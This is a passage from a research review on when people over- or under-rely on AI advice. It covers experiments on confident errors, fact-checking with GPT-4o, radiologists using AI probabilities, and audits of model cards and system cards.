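|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confident errors | 6.6 cents | 92% | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| Five confident errors | 5.4 cents | 86% | 5.3 cents | 90% |

By the end, people who had seen the confident errors were again judging the AI almost as well as the score allowed, but they were still betting about a fifth less. After the errors, they earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents for the group that had seen no confident errors.

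Participants bet on their own judgement of whether the AI was right, so someone sure that an answer was wrong could also bet high. A low bet shows doubt about whether the confidence score is informative, which is slightly different from expecting the AI to be wrong. That doubt was sensible at first, when a third of the answers people had seen were confident errors, but it was harder to justify after dozens more answers without a confident error.

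Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. One error lowered bets by half a cent, which could be chance. Three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4, but seven or nine lowered them no more than five did. Right answers given with low confidence also did some harm, but less. A group that saw five such answers later earned 4.2 cents per question.

### Mistakes a person would not make

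Language models can fail at things people find trivial, such as counting the letters in a word, and still do well on problems that most people can't solve. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people misread such failures because of "human projection", the assumption that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for an AI.

The inference works well for people because failing at something easy is stronger evidence of low ability than failing at something hard, as long as you judge the difficulty correctly. Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong student gets an easy problem right 96% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time, while a weak student gets them right 80% and 20% of the time. If the student fails the hard problem, the chance that they are strong falls from 50% to 33%. If they fail the easy one instead, it falls to 17%.

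Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT was right on 82% and people on 67%, but how hard a problem was for people had no bearing on whether ChatGPT solved it.

The researchers then paid 1,133 participants to predict performance on these problems. Some predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and the rest predicted how ChatGPT would do. Each participant made a prediction for one problem, learned the result on a different problem, and revised the prediction. People expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that humans found hard, although difficulty lowered their predictions about half as much for ChatGPT as for a person. They also lost more faith in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one,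 and gained more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

Projection can cause over-reliance as easily as under-reliance. In another experiment, the AI was right 66% of the time on two sets of problems, while humans were right 78% of the time on one set and 23% on the other. The best policy was to choose a human for the first set and the AI for the second. Participants delegated 60 problems one at a time, learning each result, and then made a final choice for each set. When the AI had a name and a chatty manner, 34% of participants chose it for both sets, presumably because they expected an AI that could solve the hard problems to solve the easy ones too. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% chose it for both.

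The field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children, to test how strange errors affect distrust. Dewey sometimes answers a different question from the one asked. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of these answers that parents had rated equally useless but not equally reasonable. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as a discussion of the best baby food, but it is a more understandable mistake.

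About 900 current or expecting parents saw either the reasonable failures or the unreasonable ones. The unreasonable failures reduced trust by 75% more than the reasonable ones did. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles. Of those who had seen unreasonable failures, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it. Those are roughly six and 15 people, so the choice of link is much stronger evidence.

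Parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so those who rejected it because of an odd failure were probably giving up good advice. But nobody had told them how accurate it was, and most people would sensibly stop asking a stranger who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food.

### When failing at easy tasks cost nothing extra

An experiment at Microsoft Research did not find the same penalty (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*). In it, 577 US adults saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to branching diagrams of seven. Each participant saw the tool fail on one, three or five of the ten, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

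Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves and earning 50 cents for each success. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, it makes sense to bid exactly what you think the chance is worth.

Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The kind of error mattered much less. People who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who had seen failures on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a gap of about five cents, so the result is evidence against a big effect, but a gap of two or three cents remains possible.

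Bids for the tool fell only slightly as its error rate rose. With a 50-cent prize, a tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 45 cents per attempt and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25. The value fell by 20 cents between those two error rates, but bids fell by only six. People undervalued the most reliable tool by the most. This comparison is rough because participants may have doubted their own prompts or disliked gambling. And since everyone saw at least one failure, the experiment can't show how much the first one reduced trust.

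One possible way to reconcile these results with those of Dreyfuss and Raux is that projection may affect what people believe more than what they pay. Anthis and colleagues did find that failures on easy diagrams did more damage to people's general expectations of AI, as measured by a questionnaire before and after. They also suggest that people mind an unexpected pattern of failure less when they can see it clearly. Their participants watched the diagrams in order of complexity, so the pattern was obvious when a tool failed on all the simple ones. Parents who received advice on baby food could not tell what would cause the next odd answer.

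Familiarity with AI may also matter. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after the AI failed at five easy tasks than after it failed at five hard ones. This difference did not appear among people who followed AI more closely, perhaps because they already knew that AI systems fail in unexpected places.

The most important difference may be how much of the record people saw. In the diagram experiment, people who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams also saw it succeed on hard ones, and under projection those successes should raise their opinion of it. In the example of the two students, a student who fails the easy problem and solves the hard one has a 37.5% chance of being strong, the same as a student who does the reverse. This holds generally in the simplest model used to score educational tests, where only the number of right answers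 matters, not which ones they were. So even people who fully projected human difficulty onto the tool could have ended up with the same opinion of it whether it failed on the easy diagrams or the hard ones. In the mathematics experiment, participants saw a single result, so nothing could offset a failure on an easy problem.

If that is right, an embarrassing failure damages trust most when people see it alone, as they would in a screenshot or on a first try. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but repeating the diagram experiment and showing people only one result would test it.

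### Explaining why the aid errs

If people distrust an AI because its mistakes make no sense to them, explaining the mistakes should help. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested this in three studies, reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. Students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and said whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer for each slide.

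The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

This is what one would expect if the explanation made errors seem more forgivable without helping people spot them. Under the distinction Guo and colleagues draw, people would rely on the aid more without getting better at choosing which outputs to reject. That is mostly a gain when the aid is more accurate than its user, because people override fewer correct outputs. With a less accurate aid, the same explanation leads people to accept more wrong output. A user who reads why a system fails also needs to know how often it fails and, preferably, how to recognise the failures.

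### How general is the aversion?

The experiments on errors use a handful of tasks, and people may be less averse to AI in general than those experiments suggest. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, combines 440 comparisons of how people respond to AI and to humans, with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations, which puts the typical response to an AI at about the 42nd percentile of responses to a human.

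Results vary widely around that average. The analysis's online results (under *Descriptive Statistics*) imply that a new study could plausibly find anything from a strong aversion (−1.20) to a substantial preference for AI (0.78). The aversion was greatest for robots (−0.83). It was −0.27 when the human alternative was an expert and absent when the human was not an expert. It was indistinguishable from zero when the AI had only limited autonomy (−0.05), which is reassuring for settings where an AI advises and a person decides. It was also indistinguishable from zero when participants knew that the AI performed better than the human (−0.11), but only 35 of the 440 comparisons were of this kind.

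The aversion has also shrunk over time, although not equally for every kind of response.

| Period | All responses | Judgements, such as competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | No estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020 onwards | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

In the most recent period, people judged AI to be as competent as humans but were still somewhat less willing to use it. The last column is the most relevant to overrides, because overrides are behaviour, and it shows that aversion has fallen but not disappeared. The early figures are based on few comparisons, with only 14 from before 2010. The analysis includes no studies after 2023, so it misses most of the period in which chatbots became an everyday tool.

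Zehnle and colleagues did not separate people who had seen the AI make mistakes from people who had not, so their trend mostly concerns the attitude people bring to an AI. It fits what Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015, when the average aversion in the meta-analysis was still about −0.4. In their studies, participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecaster.

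## Is the cause distrust of the AI or overconfidence in oneself?

Some people reject a correct answer because they underestimate the AI, and others because they overestimate themselves. The override looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Accuracy figures can correct a low opinion of the AI, but they won't help someone who already accepts the figures and still believes they can do better.

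### Adding up two judgements

In the thousand-case example, where the person was right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, the AI was right in 79% of their disagreements. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, gives the same figure for a single disagreement if the two judgements are independent and both answers were equally likely at the start. Dividing the AI's odds of being right, 9 to 1, by the person's, 7 to 3, gives odds of 27 to 7 in favour of the AI, or about 79%.

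Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication into addition. The AI's answer has log-odds of 2.20 and the person's has 0.85. When they agree, the sum is about 3.0, which means a 95% chance that they are right. When they disagree, subtracting the person's log-odds from the AI's leaves 1.35, which means a 79% chance that the AI is right. A rational person chooses the answer with the higher total log-odds.

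Suppose that Ana and Ben, who are each right 70% of the time on their own, use this AI. Ana thinks it is right only 65% of the time. Ben knows it is right 90% of the time but thinks he is right 93% of the time.

| | Believed accuracy of the AI | Believed accuracy of oneself | Resulting chance that the AI is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 65% | 70% | 44% |
| Ben | 90% | 93% | 40% |
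| Correct figures | 90% | 70% | 79% |

Ana and Ben both override the AI whenever they disagree with it. If Ana reads in a model card that the AI is right 90% of the time, her estimate rises to 79% and she has good reason to switch. The same model card contains nothing new for Ben. He needs to find out how often he himself is right, which he can't learn from a document about the AI. Many people probably underrate the AI a bit and overrate themselves a bit, and then correcting either error may be enough. Someone who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time and they are right 85% of the time would stop overriding after learning the true figure for either one.

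A researcher who recorded only overrides could not tell Ana from Ben, because the choice depends only on whether a person thinks they or the AI is more accurate. To separate the causes, researchers need to know how sure people are with and without the AI.

### Fact-checking with GPT-4o

The fact-checking experiment mentioned earlier, from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), collected this information. People recruited online judged statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could also search the web. They then gave their own probability on a slider, and anything above 50% counted as a judgement of "true". Each correct judgement earned them 35 cents, and more accurate probabilities improved their chance of winning another $20.

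The researchers adjusted GPT-4o's estimates so that they were calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements it rated at 80% were true. They explained this to participants, checked that the participants understood it, and showed them the correct answer after every statement. Participants therefore knew much more about the AI's reliability than they could have learned from a single accuracy figure.

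In the first stage, in July 2024, each of 1,501 people judged 30 statements. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI. The researchers estimated V(*x*), the share of statements that people judge correctly when the AI gives probability *x* that the statement is true. Someone who copied the AI would answer "true" above 50% and "false" below it, and would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. People who make good use of the AI's probability should never do worse than that, because they can always copy it.

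When the AI's probability was 50%, copying it would have been no better than tossing a coin, but participants got 62% right. When it was 81%, they got 79% right and would have done slightly better by copying. People's own judgement improved on the AI's when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and made things worse outside that range. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the overall average was close to the AI's. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025), Moehring describes people sometimes overriding the AI even when it rated a statement 95% likely to be true.

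### Five ways to divide the work

Agarwal and colleagues also used V(x) to predict how well people would do under arrangements the researchers had not yet tried. The predictions assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. The estimated curve was roughly convex (bending upwards), which implies that people do better on average with the AI's exact probabilities than with vaguer ones.

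In the second stage, in September 2024, about 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. In two of these, the AI decided the cases where its probability was far from 50%. One arrangement defined this as below 33% or above 69%, and the other used slightly different limits.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
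| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The share of true statements among their cases | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three probabilities, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | The share of true statements overall | 67.3% | 68.9% |

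The prediction of 73.5% is simply the result from the first stage, which used the same arrangement. Of the other predictions, the least accurate was for people working without the AI. They did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also slightly easier for people.

Automating the cases where the AI was confident and leaving the rest to people beat assisting people with every case by 2.6 percentage points. It also beat using the AI alone by 1.6 points, so human judgement still helped. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The probability in these cases was fairly close to 50%, so it gave them little information.

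This arrangement prevents the most harmful overrides without making anyone less overconfident, but it doesn't help when a person has to make every decision. In that case, seeing the AI's probability still raised people's accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, slightly below what the AI would have achieved alone.

### Too much weight on one's own evidence

Agarwal and colleagues compared judgements made with and without the AI's probability to find out why people gave the AI too little weight. Without it, a participant's stated probability reflected only their own evidence, so the researchers could check how strong that evidence was by counting how often such statements turned out to be true. They then estimated how people combined this evidence with the AI's probability, and compared the result with the best possible combination. This comparison distinguishes overconfidence, in which people change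 their answer too much in response to their own evidence, from neglect of the AI, in which they change it too little in response to the AI's probability.

The participants were mostly like Ben. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Ideal use of both sources would have raised it by 2.2. Their overconfidence was also visible in the first-stage answers, where 16% of the statements they rated as certainly true were false, and 29% of those they rated as certainly false were true.

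This breakdown is less certain than the comparison of the five arrangements because the researchers had not registered it in advance and it assumes that everyone combined the two sources of information in the same way. The researchers also considered whether people had just put in less effort. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability of being true, but this only modestly reduced the quality of their own evidence.

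If the breakdown is right, a better description of the AI would have helped these participants little, since they already responded almost as they should to the probability it gave. Seeing the right answer after every statement had not fixed the problem either.

### What happens when the AI improves

GPT-4o was a leading model in mid-2024, but newer models are much better at this task. The August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers ran the model on 5,000 of the statements and combined its probabilities with V(x) from the first stage, so the figures for people are predictions.

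| | AI alone | People decide everything, seeing the AI's probability | AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Share of cases left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

Giving people the final say on every case would slightly improve accuracy over GPT-4o alone, but would lower it by 3.4 points compared with GPT-5.6 Sol alone. People would still do better than GPT-5.6 Sol on about one case in seven, but by so little that leaving those cases to them would add less than half a point.

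The estimate assumes that people would treat a 90% from GPT-5.6 Sol as they treated a 90% from GPT-4o, but they might defer more to a model they knew was stronger. The table probably understates how good the newer model is, though, because the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked.

### Radiologists who undervalued the AI

An earlier experiment with radiologists pointed to the opposite cause. Its latest analysis appears in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without probabilities from an AI trained on about 224,000 X-rays. The researchers scored their readings against the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the conditions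 have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own estimates closer to them, but their average accuracy did not improve. They became more accurate when they saw the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

The researchers estimated the weight radiologists gave to each source's log-odds when combining information. A rational person gives both sources a weight of 1. The fact-checking paper includes a similar estimate for its participants, so the two groups can be compared. The last column below applies the weights to the simple case at the start of this section, where both answers are equally likely and both kinds of error are equally bad.

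| | Weight on the AI's evidence | Weight on one's own evidence | Own accuracy above which the person overrides a 90% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational person | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 75% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.88 | 66% |

Radiologists and fact-checkers both override the AI too readily, but correcting how they weigh evidence would affect the two groups very differently. Giving the AI's evidence its full weight would raise radiologists' threshold for overriding from 66% to about 92%, while correcting the weight they give their own evidence would barely change it. For fact-checkers, correcting the weight on the AI's evidence would raise the threshold from 75% to 80%, and correcting the weight on their own evidence would raise it to 85%.

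The radiologists therefore resemble Ana, whose problem documentation should solve, but they already had documentation. The researchers had told them how the AI was developed, how well it performed on various conditions, and how it compared with other radiologists. They had also shown the radiologists its output for 50 example patients and tested their understanding. Afterwards, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate. All of them received these materials, so the experiment can't show whether the materials helped, but the weight was still far below 1. People can accept that an AI is accurate and still give its answer too little weight when judging a particular case.

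The radiologists also made the mistake of treating the AI's judgement as independent of their own. Ana's and Ben's judgements were independent, but a radiologist and an AI looking at the same X-ray share much of their evidence, so adding their log-odds counts some of it twice. An AI probability of 30% may be high for an average patient but low for one whose X-ray already looks suspicious. A radiologist who overlooks this may become more worried when they should become less worried.

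This fits the results, in which the AI's help improved accuracy when its predicted probability was close to zero and reduced accuracy when that probability was in the middle of the range. The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray. A list of the model's inputs can help people notice what the AI is missing, but they can't learn from it how much to discount evidence that they and the AI both use.

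Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals tend to know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks, AIs and how the researchers separated people's own evidence from the AI's. The fact-checkers also saw the right answer after each statement, while the description of the radiology experiment mentions no such feedback. An experiment giving amateurs and professionals the same task would be a better test.

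The practical recommendation is similar in both studies. In the radiology data, the best arrangement gives most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. In an editorial described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the radiology study, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for a clear separation of roles.

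### People who overrate their own score

If overconfidence causes people to override correct AI output, those who overrate themselves should do it more often. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 people who answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answers. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each batch. After the first batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

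| | Share of correct advice adopted after a wrong first answer | Share of correct first answers kept against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated their score | 27% | 27% | 45% |
| Estimated it correctly | 58% | 41% | 61% |
| Underrated their score | 65% | 67% | 72% |

People who overestimated their own scores took correct advice less than half as often as those who estimated them accurately. The two groups' trust in the AI, measured by questionnaire, did not differ significantly, which suggests that distrust was not the reason.

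But the grouping creates part of this result. Suppose two people each expect to get four questions right. One accepts a correct piece of advice and scores four, and the other rejects it and scores three. The second person counts as having overrated their score, although both had the same opinion of themselves. The middle column is another reason for doubt, because people who were simply too sure of themselves should have kept their correct answers, and this group was the worst at doing so. Low skill at the task may explain much of both columns.

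Half the participants then worked through four practice questions, after which they saw the right answers and explanations of their mistakes. Among those who had misjudged their score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overrated themselves then adopted correct advice 36% of the time, up from 24%, although the change did not meet the study's strict standard for significance. Those who had underrated themselves adopted correct advice 45% of the time, down from 68%, and their accuracy fell from 73% to 55%.

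He and colleagues suggest that this group may have become overconfident after learning they were better than they had thought, or reluctant to rely on the AI after seeing its mistakes. Chance may also be partly responsible. With or without a tutorial, people who do unusually well or badly on one set of six questions tend to score closer to their usual level on the next. Still, the results are a reason not to tell everyone to be more modest or more confident, since a message that helps people who overrate themselves can harm others.

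### Experienced clinicians

Experience gives people better grounds for confidence, so it should reduce how often even unbiased people follow an AI. If there is nothing else to go on, a doctor who is right 92% of the time should override an AI that is right 90% of the time when they disagree, but a trainee who is right 70% of the time should follow it.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. In four of the five studies that measured how expertise affects attitudes, experts trusted the AI less or found it less helpful than non-experts did. Attitudes did not always carry over into behaviour. Experts followed the AI's recommendations less often in five of the ten studies that measured this, and the other five found no clear relationship.

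In two studies, experts were also less likely to follow wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues conclude that experts' lower trust may be broadly appropriate, since they have less to gain from the AI. The evidence on performance only partly supports this. Six studies found that AI helped non-experts more, but nine found similar effects for both groups and two found that it helped experts more.

A group's trust in an AI can also be right on average while many of its members trust it too much or too little. In the radiology experiment, most radiologists were less accurate than the AI, so their professional standing alone did not justify discounting it. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit from its help. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work by Martin reporting that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the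 AI.

### When accuracy is not the issue

Some people would reject the AI even if their beliefs about it and themselves were perfectly accurate. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants to find out when people prefer AI to humans. They propose that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than humans at the task and see no need for the decision to take account of the particular person it affects.

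One supplementary analysis splits decisions at the median on both measures. Positive numbers show a preference for AI and negative numbers a preference for humans, measured in standard deviations.

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Better accuracy figures are least likely to be enough in the top right cell, where people already see the AI as relatively capable and still prefer a human. Results in that cell varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a strong preference for humans (−0.88) to a slight preference for AI (0.15). Some of the analysis's other findings are less settled. For example, it found that participants responded more favourably to robots than to algorithms without a physical form, whereas the meta-analysis by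 Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion towards robots.

In MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), the researcher Jackson Lu refers to people's "psychological need to be recognized as a unique individual". The page's example is patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI for diagnosing skin cancer because they feel medical decisions require an understanding of their circumstances.

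Patients may have this preference for two different reasons. Some may believe that the AI will be less accurate for them because their case is unusual, which could be checked against accuracy figures for similar patients. Others may simply want a person to listen to them, even if they get a somewhat less accurate answer. If they understand that trade-off, it would be odd to call their choice a mistake, although a study that scored only accuracy would count it as one whenever the AI was right.

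People who have to answer for the outcome may also have good reasons to override an answer that is probably correct. Suppose an AI that is right 90% of the time classifies a scan as clear, and a doctor who is right 70% of the time thinks it shows a tumour. On the earlier assumptions, the chance of a tumour is 21%. If missing a tumour is five times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, the doctor should order the test whenever that chance is above about 17%. The doctor is therefore right to order it here, even though about four in five such tests will find nothing.

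Accountability becomes a problem when the doctor's risks differ from the patient's. A doctor who expects to be blamed for a missed tumour but not for an unnecessary test may order tests when the chance of a tumour is far too low to justify them. Better information about the AI wouldn't remove that incentive.

In the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether liability makes radiologists willing to raise their estimate of disease after seeing the AI's, but not to lower it. They found that when the AI gave a very low probability, radiologists lowered their own on average and became more accurate. But the radiologists were reading old cases for a study, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers, so fear of blame may have a stronger effect in ordinary practice.

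## What does model documentation tell its readers?

Someone deciding whether to override an AI needs to know how likely it is to be wrong on a case like the one in front of them. Developers rarely write documentation for that person. They mostly write for people who choose a model, build software on it or judge whether it is safe to release, and those readers need different facts. A document can therefore be accurate and detailed without helping a user decide whether to accept an answer.

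### Model cards, labels and system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers release every trained model with a record of one or two pages. They suggested nine sections:

- Model details, such as the developer, date, version and licence.
- Intended use, including uses the model is not suited to.
- Factors that might change performance, such as groups of people, equipment or lighting.
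- Metrics, meaning the measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them.
- Evaluation data.
- Training data.
- Quantitative analyses, with results for each factor and for combinations of factors.
- Ethical considerations.
- Caveats and recommendations.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a smile detector that breaks its error rates down by age and gender. One of these is the false discovery rate, the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong, which was much higher for older men than for other groups. This rate is close to what a user needs because it applies to a label the detector has already given. When the detector labels an older man as smiling, the user can see how often such labels are wrong, which an overall accuracy figure would not show.

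Mitchell and colleagues list seven groups of readers, from developers and policymakers to people affected by a model, but not the person who decides whether to accept a particular output. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) introduces a one-page "Model Facts" label for that person, based on product information for food and drugs. The label gives the model's name, location and version, a summary, the model's method of calculating risk and its performance, directions for use, and warnings. The paper's example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its label warns clinicians not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation, or after a patient has had a first episode of sepsis.

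Such warnings can matter more than accuracy. Sendak and colleagues describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals had sent them to intensive care and treated them more aggressively. A doctor using the score to decide whom to send home should override it for these patients, even though it was accurate for patients who received that care. Test results would not have revealed the problem, but a clear statement of what the model was for might have.

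Sendak and colleagues offered the label as a draft that still needed rigorous testing. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, where they worked, now makes such labels for its machine learning projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish much longer documents called system cards, which report capability and safety tests for a new model. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) collects 22 recent model and system cards, which total about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading.

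### A system card and a tax question

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. Six days later, it expanded the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) to explain which tests it built after training the model and to caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". In a shorter safety overview, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without refusing more harmless ones.

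Suppose an accountant asks GPT-6 Astra whether a client can deduct an expense, and disagrees with the answer. The accountant wants to know how often the model is right about deductions, and ideally how often it is right when an accountant disagrees. Results on harmful requests don't help with that. The caution about reliability is sensible and might make the accountant rely on the model less overall, but it applies equally to every answer, so it can't help the accountant choose which ones to reject.

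Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 opens with a summary that reports gains over Claude Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and long knowledge-work tasks, then turns to evaluations of the model's risks. The accountant could reasonably conclude that the new model is better than the old one, but would still not know how often it is right about tax. These documents mainly help outsiders judge whether a model is safe to release, which justifies much of their length.

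Model documentation often contains little information about false answers. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used three language models to score the public documentation of 50 AI models from large and small developers. Each model could earn up to four points for information on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Together, the 50 models lost 124 of the 200 available points. Some leading developers scored about 80% overall, but the score measures how fully a document covers a list of topics, so a document with a high score could still be of little use to a user.

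### What the audits found

Smaller models tend to come with too little information. Many developers share their models on Hugging Face, a website that displays each model's README file under the heading "Model Card". *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) points out that the site doesn't check what the file contains.

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) searched 32,111 of these cards for standard sections, using data from October 2022. More than half of the models on the site had no card, but those with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

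| | Training section | Evaluation section | Limitations section |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32,111 cards | 74.3% | 15.4% | 17.4% |
| Cards of the 100 most popular models | 81% | 47% | 39% |

Only 27.2% of limitations sections discussed the limits of the model itself, which is about 5% of all cards. Some contained disclaimers, and others discussed gaps in the training data. Evaluation sections tended to give one result for a whole test set, without separate results for different groups of cases.

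A Hugging Face employee who wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models needed only about 40 minutes for each. Testing the model is probably harder, and a developer who has never measured its accuracy on different types of case can't report it.

A newer count gives a similar figure for limitations, but it is weak evidence about whether documentation has improved since 2022. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automated tool to turn the documentation of 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads, into standardised records. The tool found limitations for 16.7% of the models. But it found intended uses for none of them and a meaningful description for only 211, so it clearly missed a lot of text that a human reader would have found.

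Mamirov and colleagues looked more closely at 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that many mentioned limitations but few described them in any depth. Information about usage appeared under 97 different headings, so a reader who has found it in one card may have to search for it in the next.

### What readers ask for

*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Each participant saw the same model described in a model card, a Model Facts label and a checklist for research papers. The paper identifies four main informational needs.

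Clinicians wanted to know which patients the model had learned from, so that they could compare them with their own patients. One clinician asked whether a model trained only on patients with cancer at one stage of spread would still work for a patient at the next stage. Clinicians also wanted to know how many patients were in the training data, which the Model Facts label left out. But a model can perform badly on a group that was well represented in training, so test results for similar patients would be better evidence than similarity to the training data.

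They also wanted performance figures they could use in practice. Documents often report the AUC, or area under the curve. For a model that predicts a disease, this is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But a doctor assessing one patient isn't comparing two patients. One clinician noted that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still have the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for a particular question. Sendak and colleagues had made the same criticism in 2020, though their label included the AUC.

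The third need was clear boundaries on use. The AI experts complained that developers often described these boundaries vaguely, and admitted that people without clinical training struggle to judge which warnings matter. Some proposed that the software block predictions for patients outside the model's intended group. Clinicians disagreed on this proposal. One objected that some people in their sixties function like people over 80, and wanted to leave such judgements to the doctor.

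Finally, participants wanted the information inside the software they already used, with a short summary first and details on request. They liked the first page of the Model Facts label best and the model card least. That comparison is only suggestive because everyone saw the documents in the same order and the 16 participants were a convenience sample.

Mingels and Penders (2026) later analysed the same interviews and found that clinicians cared most about how to act on an output, while the experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. This may partly explain why experts write documents that clinicians find unhelpful. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format that presents the same evaluation results differently to different types of reader.

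People outside medicine have similar complaints. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people about documentation for a model that classifies the sentiment of text. Ten were experts in fields such as machine learning and AI ethics, and the rest were analysts without that training. One expert compared standard model cards to summaries of academic papers. Another thought that even well-formatted definitions would help little without an explanation of why the results mattered.

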